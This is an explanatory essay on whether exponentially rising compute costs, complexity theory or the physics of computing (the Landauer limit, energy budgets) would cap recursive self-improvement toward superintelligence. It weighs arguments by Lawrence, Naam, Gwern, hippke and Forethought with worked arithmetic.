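# Would exponentially rising costs rule out superintelligent AI as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion?

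## The comparison with perpetual motion and what it claims

Superintelligence means a system, or group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many people who expect it think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If progress speeds up with each round, the process becomes an intelligence explosion, which some writers call the singularity. Critics have compared this prospect with a perpetual motion machine, a device that would run forever, or do useful work, without fuel. Some mean that a law of nature prevents it, while others mean that each further step in capability multiplies the computing power required until nobody can pay for the next step.

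Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, made the comparison in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He asks readers to imagine that in 1925, with cars already changing society and the stock market soaring, every major manufacturer is investing heavily to be first with a car that needs no fuel. He wonders whether the billions that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, is putting into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. Lawrence expects AI in general to transform the world as much as the automobile did, but in his main text he calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion". In a footnote, he writes that the equivalent of perpetual motion is, strictly speaking, a "superintelligence singularity". The two claims differ because superintelligence might arrive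 without a singularity.

He has since repeated the comparison as a question. In his slides for two Cambridge talks, Lawrence (2026), *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, from March, and Lawrence (2026), *Information and Intelligence*, from October, he sets the promise of superintelligence beside that of perpetual motion and asks, "Same fundamental impossibility?" In the notes to *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, he hopes to "deflate unrealistic promises about superintelligence" and asks whether we can understand the limits of intelligent systems as rigorously as those of engines. He is developing a formal theory of information and entropy to that end, though he admitted in the 2025 post that it had a long way to go.

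The comparison also appears, second-hand, in *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a main topic. Perpetual motion is impossible because it violates thermodynamics, so the writer asks whether a similar proof rules out recursive self-improvement. The writer finds several kinds of limits but no such proof. In the writer's view, self-improvement would outpace human research and later level off, because the Earth holds only so much computing hardware and somebody has to manufacture more. One reader objected that the post shows that limits exist but gives little indication of how far self-improvement could go before reaching them.

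### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The idea that the comparison disputes dates from 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

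Those steps don't address what each better machine costs to design, build or run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who restated Good's thesis in 2013, treated this as the main open issue. He framed it in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further a system improves when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself. The process accelerates if those returns are high and fades if they are low.

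The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from an intelligence explosion (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the whole range of human intellectual tasks). Self-improvement is recursive when an upgraded system is better able to find further upgrades. An explosion may follow if the pace of improvement increases. A system could also keep improving itself for decades, a little more slowly each year, without an explosion.

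The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, makes a similar distinction when discussing existing systems. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a learning framework designed and fixed by humans. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further. It modifies its own coding software, tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and can get better at making the next modification. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that help to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman accepts that such systems improve parts of their own machinery, but denies that they come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He asks how a process that optimises within a prescribed space could ever arrive at calculus or quantum mechanics, an objection that has little to do with cost.

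### Why no budget buys perpetual motion

Two laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. The first law of thermodynamics is that energy changes form but never appears from nothing. A machine must therefore take in at least as much energy as the work it delivers, so a car without an energy source cannot keep pushing air out of its way.

The second law of thermodynamics rules out some perpetual motion machines that the first law allows. Imagine a ship that draws heat from the sea, turns it into motion, and returns it to the water through friction. The ship conserves energy, as the first law requires, but it violates the second law, under which the entropy of an isolated system never falls (dH/dt ≥ 0 in Lawrence's slides, where H is entropy). Entropy is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out. The second law therefore limits every heat engine. An engine running between a hot source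 at absolute temperature T₁ and colder surroundings at T₂ can turn at most the fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. The ship's source and surroundings are the same sea at the same temperature, so this fraction is zero and the heat cannot move the ship.

Neither law depends on money. A flywheel that keeps 99% of its energy from one turn to the next has about 37% left after a hundred turns. Better bearings might raise the figure to 99.9%, which would leave about 90% after a hundred turns. Spending more can keep the wheel turning for longer, but no amount of spending can make it turn forever while also driving a pump, because the share of energy it keeps each turn would have to exceed 100%.

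Self-improving AI does not conflict with these laws, since nobody expects it to run without electricity. Even the self-sustaining process that Klainerman describes would use power, computing resources and data. The comparison therefore needs a further law, about intelligence, that would rule out runaway improvement in the way that the second law rules out some engines. Lawrence poses this as an open question in his slides and looks for the answer near the Landauer limit, the least energy that a computer must dissipate to erase one bit of information.

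### The cost argument

A different argument, which needs no new law, is that linear progress takes exponential resources. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers makes it in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), and *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same idea to training data. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a LessWrong user called hippke imagines an AI with an intelligence of 200 points that runs on one kilowatt, and supposes that a few more points take ten times the power. Hippke offers these numbers as a mock-up, not as measurements, and gives a probability of about 80% to the underlying assumption that general intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

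Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some scale of ability has equal steps, or increments, that mean something.
2. Each increment multiplies the required resources by the same factor.
3. The resources available for AI are finite.
4. More increments separate today's systems from superintelligence than those resources will buy.
5. No cheaper route exists. Better algorithms run out of gains, and many cheaper systems working together cannot do what the one unaffordable system would do.

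If all five hold, improvement stalls short of superintelligence. In the strongest version of the comparison, it also stalls early, at a level that matters little.

The claim that each increment multiplies the cost is what "exponential cost" means here. In symbols,

C(n) = C₀ · bⁿ

where C₀ is the cost of the present level of capability, n is the number of increments above it, and b is the factor by which each increment multiplies the cost. Turned round, the formula gives the level that a budget C will reach: n = log(C/C₀) / log b. Capability grows as the logarithm of resources. Suppose b = 10, so that each increment costs one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. A budget a million times larger than today's then buys six increments, because 10⁶ is a million. A seventh takes ten million times today's budget. The factor matters a great deal: at b = 2, the same millionfold increase buys 19 increments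 and very nearly a twentieth.

Cost here usually means compute, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Training compute is what it takes to build a model, and inference compute is what the model uses each time it runs. The two can behave differently, and writers do not always distinguish them. For example, Hippke's kilowatt is the power a finished system draws, but the conclusion is about the resources needed to train ever larger models.

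The increments also need careful definition. Chess has a good scale, the Elo rating system. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explains that a player rated 100 points above another can expect to win 64% of the time. This holds anywhere on the scale, so a 100-point step always means the same thing. General intelligence has no such agreed scale. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), Lawrence complained that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming humans in every intelligent capability but never defines intelligence itself.

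The choice of scale can even change whether growth is exponential. Suppose each increment doubles the research that a system completes in a day and requires ten times the compute. For the same machines, the compute required then grows exponentially with the number of increments, but only as roughly the 3.3rd power of research per day, which is steep but not exponential. The exponent is 3.3 because 2 to the power 3.3 is about ten.

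### Three conclusions and a price

People who compare superintelligence with perpetual motion may be drawing any of three conclusions, and discussions often run them together.

One claim is that superintelligence is impossible, meaning that nothing much smarter than a human can exist, however much anyone spends. A participant in the discussion under hippke's post came close to this, suggesting that evolution had brought human IQ to a range of 50 to 200 and that the scale might level off at 210. Others replied that evolution selected for many things besides intelligence, so humans are unlikely to be near the limit, and that a machine no smarter than the smartest human but a thousand times faster would be transformative anyway. None of these arguments depends on how much each increase in intelligence costs.

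A weaker claim is that superintelligence is possible, at a price one could in principle calculate, but that no company or state will ever be able to pay that price or find it worth paying. The five premises lead to this claim, and hippke comes close to it in writing that larger models may become "prohibitively expensive (or financially unattractive)".

Lawrence's footnote supports the third conclusion, that superintelligence is reachable but not through runaway self-improvement. For example, suppose each increment doubles the speed at which a system does research, but the next increment takes ten times as much research as the last. Each round then lasts five times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the second takes five months, the third about two years and the fourth more than ten. Self-improvement continues indefinitely without exploding. People might still reach superintelligence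 by adding hardware and money from outside the loop.

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a stricter kind of slowdown. If each generation of a system improves by half as much as the previous one, the system can improve itself infinitely many times without exceeding twice its original intelligence, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 2. Exponentially rising costs set no such maximum, because intelligence would then grow with the logarithm of the resources used, which increases slowly but without limit.

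Thermodynamics rules out a perpetual motion machine at any price, whereas an exponentially rising cost is still finite at every level. If b = 10, the twentieth increment costs 10²⁰ times as much as the present level, which is absurdly expensive but finite. The cost imposes a ceiling only when resources are finite. With a budget R, the highest affordable level is log(R/C₀) / log b, rounded down, so the ceiling depends on the budget, the starting cost C₀ and the factor b. Investors can raise R, and better chips or algorithms can lower C₀ or perhaps b. If the budget grew by a constant factor every year, the ceiling would rise by a constant number of increments a year for as long as the growth lasted.

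A ceiling can also be very high. Hippke concluded that exponential improvement would probably break down before a singularity. One commenter answered that Hippke's assumptions show only that it breaks down at some point, which is true of any growth in a finite universe. The commenter imagined self-improvement petering out after ten doublings beyond human intelligence, leaving an AI that cost a dollar an hour and beat people at every cognitive task as soundly as AlphaZero beats them at chess. The commenter would still call that a singularity. Whether rising costs rule out superintelligence therefore depends on how much each increment costs, how many increments it takes to matter, and how much anyone can spend. A law like those of thermodynamics would make those numbers irrelevant, and *What are the limits of superintelligence?* suggests looking for one in mathematics, computability and physics.

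## What computational complexity theory shows

Computational complexity theory contains mathematical laws about how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with the size of its input. Sorting a list of n items takes about n log n steps, so doubling the list's length only slightly more than doubles the work. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through n cities, and every known method that guarantees the best route can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. If designing a mind is more like the travelling salesman problem than like sorting, a self-improving AI's progress might slow down very quickly.

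Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer who was then teaching at Singularity University, made this argument in two guest posts in early 2014 for the blog of the novelist Charlie Stross. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which each generation of AI designs a smarter one in less time than the last, so that the whole process is over almost instantly. But in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, he says that nothing about neuroscience, computation or philosophy prevents digital minds.

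Naam's main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons, so chemists approximate. The fastest and least accurate approximations take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system, so doubling the system quadruples the work. He then asks what would happen if designing intelligence were also an N² problem.

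### Naam's recurrence

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam's initial answer, which was that an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam called this "not escape velocity".

The 70% is √2/2. An AI of intelligence 2 does twice the work of a team of intelligence 1, and if difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, twice the work gets √2, or about 1.41, times as far. Measured from the team's own level, that gives a new AI of intelligence 1.41, which is 70% of 2. But the team had already built an AI of intelligence 2, so the calculation should start there, which gives 2 × 1.41 = 2.83, an improvement of 41%. Naam's updated post makes this correction. The AI now designs one that is 40% more intelligent, which designs one 19% more intelligent, and so on until the total gain reaches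 a doubling.

The second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, extends the idea with a graph by a reader, Paul Baumbart. The caption defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and assumes that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. To reconstruct the arithmetic, suppose an entity of intelligence x does x units of work, and let D(y) be the difficulty of creating intelligence y. Since one unit of work produces intelligence 2, the successor's intelligence y satisfies D(y)/D(2) = x.

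| Difficulty D(y) | Successor | Successive levels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| y (linear) | y = 2x | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | none |
| y² (quadratic) | y = 2√x | 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 | 4 |
| eʸ (exponential) | y = 2 + ln x | 1, 2, 2.69, 2.99, 3.10 | about 3.15 |

The ceiling is the level at which an AI can only create an AI equal to itself (y = x). The quadratic row matches the figures in Naam's updated post: 2.83 is 41% above 2, 3.36 is 19% above 2.83, and the ceiling of 4 is double the first AI's level. Naam gives no numbers for the exponential case but describes it as the bottom line on the graph, which fits a ceiling below 4.

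He concludes that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. This is true of the recurrence, but the ceiling varies enormously with the kind of non-linearity. If difficulty grows as y to the power 1.5, the ceiling is 8. With a power of 1.1, it is 2,048, so an AI could improve until it did AI research two thousand times as well as the team that started the process. Knowing that difficulty is exponential doesn't determine the ceiling either. If each unit of intelligence doubles the difficulty, the ceiling is 4, the same as in the quadratic case. If each unit multiplies it by ten, the ceiling is about 2.4.

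Nobody knows which of these curves is right. In an early rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely.

### Why the curves level off

The levelling off also depends on the assumption that each generation has the same amount of time and the same machines, so that only the designer's intelligence changes. If every generation could do ten times as much work, the exponential rule would become y = 2 + ln(10x), and its ceiling would rise from 3.15 to about 6.1. Under the quadratic rule, the ceiling would rise from 4 to 40. If each generation could do ten times as much work as the one before, neither rule would have a ceiling, although under exponential difficulty each tenfold increase would add only a little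 over 2.3 units. Naam acknowledges that the curves leave out new hardware arriving over time.

The recurrence also makes every generation start again from nothing. Gwern objected to the 70% figure that an AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no work. The same objection applies to the corrected version, because if an AI can keep its existing design, its work should go towards the next improvement. If each generation's work adds to that of all earlier generations, the levels under quadratic difficulty become 2, 3.46, 5.08 and 6.80, and they keep rising by nearly two units per generation, without limit. Under exponential difficulty the ceiling also disappears, but the level is still below 9 after a hundred generations.

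A commenter in *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*, a LessWrong discussion, gave a version of the argument without equations. The commenter argued that if each jump in intelligence adds the same amount but is twice as hard as the last, progress levels off, "perhaps at a level much above a genius". But if effort continues and accumulates, such progress slows without reaching a ceiling, because returns that grow as the logarithm of effort have no upper bound, as a footnote to another LessWrong post, *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning*, points out. Gains that halve each time would instead add up to a finite total.

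Naam also offers a real-world example. Corporations are already far more intelligent than any one person, he argues, and Intel used tens of thousands of people and its own processors to design better processors, yet the doubling time stayed roughly constant, with no hard takeoff. This is reasonable evidence that a feedback loop need not accelerate, but poor evidence for the recurrence. Under the quadratic rule, each generation of chips would have improved by less than the last, and progress would have levelled off instead of doubling steadily. Intel could also put more people and money into each generation, which Baumbart's model does not allow for.

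These curves don't give dates, because the horizontal axis counts generations. A process that levels off after five generations could take a week or fifty years to do so. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is more pessimistic about growth towards infinity than other recent models, identifies the time each generation takes as a neglected parameter.

### From hard problems to weak machines

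Naam's N² is an odd choice for an argument from computational complexity, because complexity theorists would class an N² problem as tractable. The famous hard problems are NP-hard. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, in a number of steps that grows only as some fixed power of the input size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has found an algorithm that quickly solves every instance of even one NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

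Gwern reconstructs a more general argument that starts from these problems:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes, such as NP-hard.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
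5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

So an AI that becomes the best agent changes little, and so do all AIs together. (The claim about all AIs is a further premise, since a billion small effects can add up to a large one.) Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks each of the five is questionable or false. He also thinks any one of several objections destroys the argument, which overstates the strength of some of them.

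The argument's first mistake is to draw a conclusion about agents from theorems about problems. A hardness theorem relates the size of a problem, such as the number of cities, atoms or logical clauses in it, to the number of steps needed to solve it. The theorem applies equally to every solver, so it cannot rank one above another. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, Aaronson adds, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours, not a fast way to solve arbitrary NP problems.

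A commenter on *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning* gives the example of 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a long list of three-part conditions. People are very bad at solving it unaided, but with computers and specialised solvers they can now handle vastly larger instances. One planning program that Gwern cites worked through a more general satisfiability problem with over a million variables and 108 million clauses. Solvers improved enormously even though the problem's complexity class stayed the same.

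Board games show the same gap between theorem and performance. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued that because some mathematical problems are provably hard, people who work on them need never fear running out of work. Gwern replied that chess and Go are also provably hard, and machines beat us at both. A commenter in Hacker News' discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* objected that the hardness results for these games apply only to boards of arbitrarily large size. People play on a board of fixed size, so the complexity class is irrelevant. The commenter is right, so Gwern's example doesn't show AI overcoming a hardness theorem. But the objection weakens Myhrvold's argument even more, because it means the theorem never applied to the contest between people and machines.

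Naam's version of the argument requires a theorem in which n is a level of intelligence, and no such theorem exists. To prove that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² steps, or eᴺ, someone would first have to define the task as precisely as the travelling salesman problem is defined. The N² comes from simulating molecules. It might be a good guess about AI research, but only measurement could show that.

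### Answers that are good enough

Gwern first disputes the premise that the tasks are hard at all. Theorems about NP-hard problems usually concern the worst case and the exact optimum, and practical work seldom requires either. Programs have found the provably shortest tour of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A delivery company doesn't need to eliminate the remaining twentieth of a percent, which might take an enormous amount of computing.

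"Easy on average" is a vaguer claim, and another participant in the Hacker News discussion complained that it means little until someone specifies which instances the average covers. Delivery routes are mostly easy to plan, but cryptographers deliberately choose problems that are hard almost every time. For those problems, Gwern relies instead on the objection that an agent can often change the problem. Intelligence agencies facing good encryption have stolen keys, planted bugs in hardware and tapped the cables between data centres. A warehouse robot with poor vision can do its job if someone puts barcodes on the floor.

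Naam lists protein folding among the problems that resisted decades of growth in computing power, but it has been partly solved without simulating every atom as the protein folds. Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from known structures instead.

These objections defeat the argument wherever a nearly optimal answer is good enough, which includes much practical work. They are much weaker against Naam's recurrence, because his N² already describes an approximate method. He also warns that an approximation may be wrong, which matters for an AI trying to redesign itself. An AI can test a new design before relying on it, but testing also takes resources. A small error in a delivery route is also easier to tolerate than a small error in a successor.

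### Faster machines and more of them

Complexity classes ignore constant factors. If one computer runs an algorithm a thousand times faster than another, the algorithm's complexity class is the same on both. Gwern argues that better code and specialised chips can bring gains of several orders of magnitude, enough to solve problems two or ten times as large, and that this is more than a slight difference.

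Whether that is right depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. If the work grows with the square of the input size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle an input about 32 times larger. If the work doubles with every additional item, the same machine can handle only ten more items, whatever number it started with, so a limit of 1,000 items would rise to 1,010. Gwern's third premise, that the best agent solves only slightly larger problems, therefore holds when the agent needs exact answers to exponentially hard problems.

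Adding more computers has the same effect as making one computer faster. Gwern is right that Naam assumes fixed resources, and that humans have never had to work under such a restriction. Gwern suggests calculating how much more computing each doubling of intelligence takes and then acquiring it, instead of calculating how much less intelligence each unit of computing adds. But this changes the subject as much as it refutes the argument. Extra resources raise the limit on intelligence by an amount that depends on how steeply the required computing rises and how quickly the resources arrive, and the argument from rising costs was already about those two rates.

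One commenter on *Is recursive self improvement relevant in the deep learning* argues, roughly correctly, that the complexity argument counts against fast takeoff but not against intelligence far beyond the human level. The commenter adds that even the case against fast takeoff fails if an AI can expand its resources fast enough to make up for the poor scaling. Another commenter notes that, over a short period, many one-off efficiency gains can look as good as an algorithm that scales better. Asymptotic theory describes what happens as problem size goes to infinity, and a self-improving AI might become dangerous or useful long before that.

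### When a small lead is enough

Even a low ceiling on intelligence could leave room for superintelligence. Naam counts anything short of runaway growth as a failure to take off, which Gwern calls a straw man. Good and Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay on the singularity Naam was answering, required machines only to surpass human intelligence, not to keep improving forever.

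The units matter here too, because intelligence 1 in Naam's example is the entire team that built the first AI. An AI stuck at the exponential ceiling of 3.15 would do AI research at more than three times that whole team's rate. This would be disappointing as a singularity, but it would still be an extraordinary capacity for research. Naam fairly replies that the first smarter-than-human AI will not come close to matching everyone who contributed to it, once we count the people who developed the chips and the metallurgy behind them. That lowers the starting point and slows the first steps, but the ceiling would still be important.

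Gwern's biological comparison is suggestive but loose. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. Each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, and a cat doesn't seem eleven times as clever as a mouse. Yet humans came to control the planet despite these diminishing returns. Neuron count is a crude measure of what a brain can do, though, since elephants have 267 billion neurons and don't control the planet. The comparison shows that diminishing returns can go together with enormous consequences, but it doesn't show how large the consequences of the next step would be.

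Chess gives a cleaner test, because its rating system turns a difference in skill into a probability. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess engine Komodo stood at 3358 in 2016, a gap of 476 points. The engine's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

Gwern treats Komodo's expected score of 94% as its chance of winning each game, and calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so 94% could also mean that Komodo wins 88% of games and draws the rest. In that case Carlsen would never win a game, so he couldn't win a match either.

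Smaller leads also compound, but over more games. If we ignore draws, a player with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning each game, about a 75% chance of winning a five-game match, and more than a 99% chance of winning a 101-game match. Gwern gives other examples, such as an investor who beats the market by 1% a year, or a shipping company that removes the last 1–2% of waste in a business with a profit margin of a few percent.

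Chess provides the strongest objection to the claim that superintelligence would stall at a level of little consequence. Progress in computer chess followed the pattern critics describe, in which steady gains require exponentially more resources. A graph from Princeton CITP shows computer ratings rising in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. That linear progress was enough to take computers from losing to the best humans to beating them almost every time.

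A small advantage compounds only over many contests or decisions in which skill affects the result. It is unlikely to decide a single gamble, and a task with no rival may reward a slightly better answer only slightly. Winning also does not make the next improvement easier to find. Komodo's lead over Carlsen, for example, would not have made its next hundred rating points easier to gain.

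## What the physics of computing allows

Thermodynamics limits computing, and physicists found the connection by studying an imaginary perpetual motion machine. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell described a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, that watches the molecules in a gas and operates a door between two chambers. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one chamber heats up, the other cools down, and an engine could run on the difference without fuel. Lawrence writes in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* that the demon was an inspiration for his comparison of superintelligence to perpetual motion. One resolution is that the demon has to remember what it sees. It must eventually erase its memory to make room, and erasing gives off enough heat to cancel the gain.

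The physicist Rolf Landauer put a figure on this in 1961. Erasing one bit of information must dissipate at least

E = k_B T ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 K), this Landauer limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. It matters because ordinary computers erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the gate keeps no record of which. Most processors discard many bits per clock cycle in this way, as many as one per gate, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016).

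*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that switching in a modern computer uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, several thousand times the Landauer limit. Experimenters have verified the limit with colloidal particles, ion traps and tiny magnets, but ordinary memory may never reach it. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), researchers counted single electrons on silicon memory cells and found that erasure used more energy than the limit even with effectively unlimited time. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026), which models standard chip circuits, attributes the gap largely to the heat released when the capacitor holding a bit discharges.

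A reversible computer could in principle go below the limit, because the limit applies only to erasure. Such a machine keeps enough information to run every step backwards. For example, a gate that takes in A and B might output A and a bit showing whether A and B differ, which together are enough to recover B. After copying out its answer, the machine runs backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. It would still have to erase some bits, as Anders Sandberg points out in *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), because correcting an error means erasing an accidentally flipped bit. It would also have to run slowly, since forcing a circuit to change state quickly wastes energy.

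Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy allow a kilogram of matter to process at most c²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. A conventional computer would overheat long before reaching that rate. A one-kilogram machine erasing bits that fast would give off about a thousand times as much power as the Sun, even if each erasure released only the Landauer minimum of heat.

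### How many orders of magnitude remain

Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in 2025. Suppose a future developer uses one terawatt of power, a little less than the generating capacity of the United States, for a year on one training run. Suppose too that its computers work at the Landauer limit and erase 10⁴ bits per FLOP.

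- Energy: 10¹² W × 3.2 × 10⁷ s = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ J
- Bits erased: 3.2 × 10¹⁹ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ = 1.1 × 10⁴⁰
- Training compute: 1.1 × 10⁴⁰ / 10⁴ = 1.1 × 10³⁶ FLOP

That is 2.2 billion times the compute for Grok 4, or 9.3 orders of magnitude. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and its whole output for a year would allow 23.9 orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4 used. If each increment of capability multiplies the cost by b, the number of increments is the number of orders of magnitude divided by log₁₀ b.

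| b | Increments from one terawatt for a year | Increments from the whole Sun for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.0 | 79.5 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 23.9 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 8.0 |

Any computer that erases bits therefore has a ceiling. But a terawatt at b = 2 allows more increments than the Sun's entire output at b = 10, so b matters more than the choice between a national power grid and a star. At b = 1,000, a terawatt allows three increments, and enclosing the Sun would add only about five more.

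The other assumptions matter less, because each tenfold error moves the total by only one order of magnitude. Present chips come close to 10⁴ erasures per FLOP. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a figure of about 148,000 transistors in Nvidia's H100 for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If 10% of them switch in a cycle, which is typical, there are about 15,000 switches per operation. Counting all 148,000 transistors as erasures would lower the terawatt's 9.3 orders of magnitude to 8.2. Assuming 10 erasures per FLOP, which a chip with far fewer transistors per operation might approach, would raise it to 12.3. Running for ten years instead of one adds one order of magnitude.

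Thermal noise would randomly flip a bit protected by only the minimum energy, and Ho and colleagues think that storing it reliably takes ten to a hundred times as much. They also count the energy lost in charging the wires between transistors. Their best estimate for the limit of CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's chips, is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than current processors. At that rate, a terawatt-year would still allow computation to grow by 8.5 orders of magnitude, although four-bit operations are less precise than those in most training runs. Most of that growth would come from using far more energy, so it doesn't depend on exotic hardware.

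The limit falls in proportion to temperature, but on Earth the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the saving from running a computer colder. Pumping one joule of heat from a chip at 3 K into surroundings at 300 K takes at least 99 joules of work, which brings the total to at least the 100 joules the chip would have used at 300 K. Space is cold enough to make a refrigerator unnecessary, but a surface at 3 K radiates less than five millionths of a watt per square metre. Radiating a terawatt at that temperature would take a radiator more than 400 times the area of the Earth's surface.

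Waste heat could also become a problem on the ground. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, expect it to constrain AI more than data or capital will in the coming decades. A terawatt from fossil or nuclear fuel adds about 0.002 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface, while human greenhouse gas emissions have added roughly 3. Waste heat would rival that warming only above a thousand terawatts, a thousand times the figure in the table. Solar power would add less waste heat, because panels mostly redirect heat that would have arrived anyway.

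None of these figures includes better algorithms. Researchers usually account for them with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that software could add about 12 orders of magnitude. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, so a future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than a human learner if each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution searches without foresight. With about 6 orders of magnitude from chips and 5 from energy captured on Earth, the total is 23, or 32 if all of the Sun's energy were captured.

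Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the software figure of 12 orders of magnitude is the roughest part because no physical law sets it. Even half of those orders of magnitude, though, would increase the room above today's systems by two-thirds in the terawatt case.

### What a brain costs to run

Hippke's post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, starts from the same limit. Hippke assumes that the Landauer limit holds and that reversible computing is impractical, gives the two together a 90% probability, and arrives at an energy price of about one euro per 10²² FLOP. One commenter objected that this price reflects conservative assumptions about current technology, and put the chance that it is a real physical limit below 1%. The commenter is right that physics allows a much lower price. At 10⁴ erasures per FLOP, 10²² FLOP takes 0.08 kilowatt-hours at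 the Landauer limit, which costs less than two cents at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Even at Hippke's price of one euro per 10²² FLOP, the energy for Grok 4's training compute would cost €50,000, and ten billion euros would buy 200,000 times as much compute. That price would prevent very little, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on Hippke's other assumption, that intelligence grows more slowly than compute. Hippke supports this partly by arguing that getting the same result in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because parallel computing is never perfectly efficient and because power rises steeply with a chip's clock frequency. This argument is about the cost of speed, and it doesn't show that greater intelligence is expensive.

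Several commenters pointed to the human brain, which uses about 20 watts. Over 20 years, that comes to

20 W × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 3.5 MWh

One commenter estimated that a brain uses 3 MWh by the age of 20, and argued that physics must allow somebody to train an intelligence with an IQ of 200 for that much energy, because 20-year-olds with such IQs exist. The commenter priced the energy at $30. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the 3.5 MWh a brain uses in 20 years costs $350, which is still trivial. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 14 GWh, enough to run 4,000 brains from birth to the age of 20.

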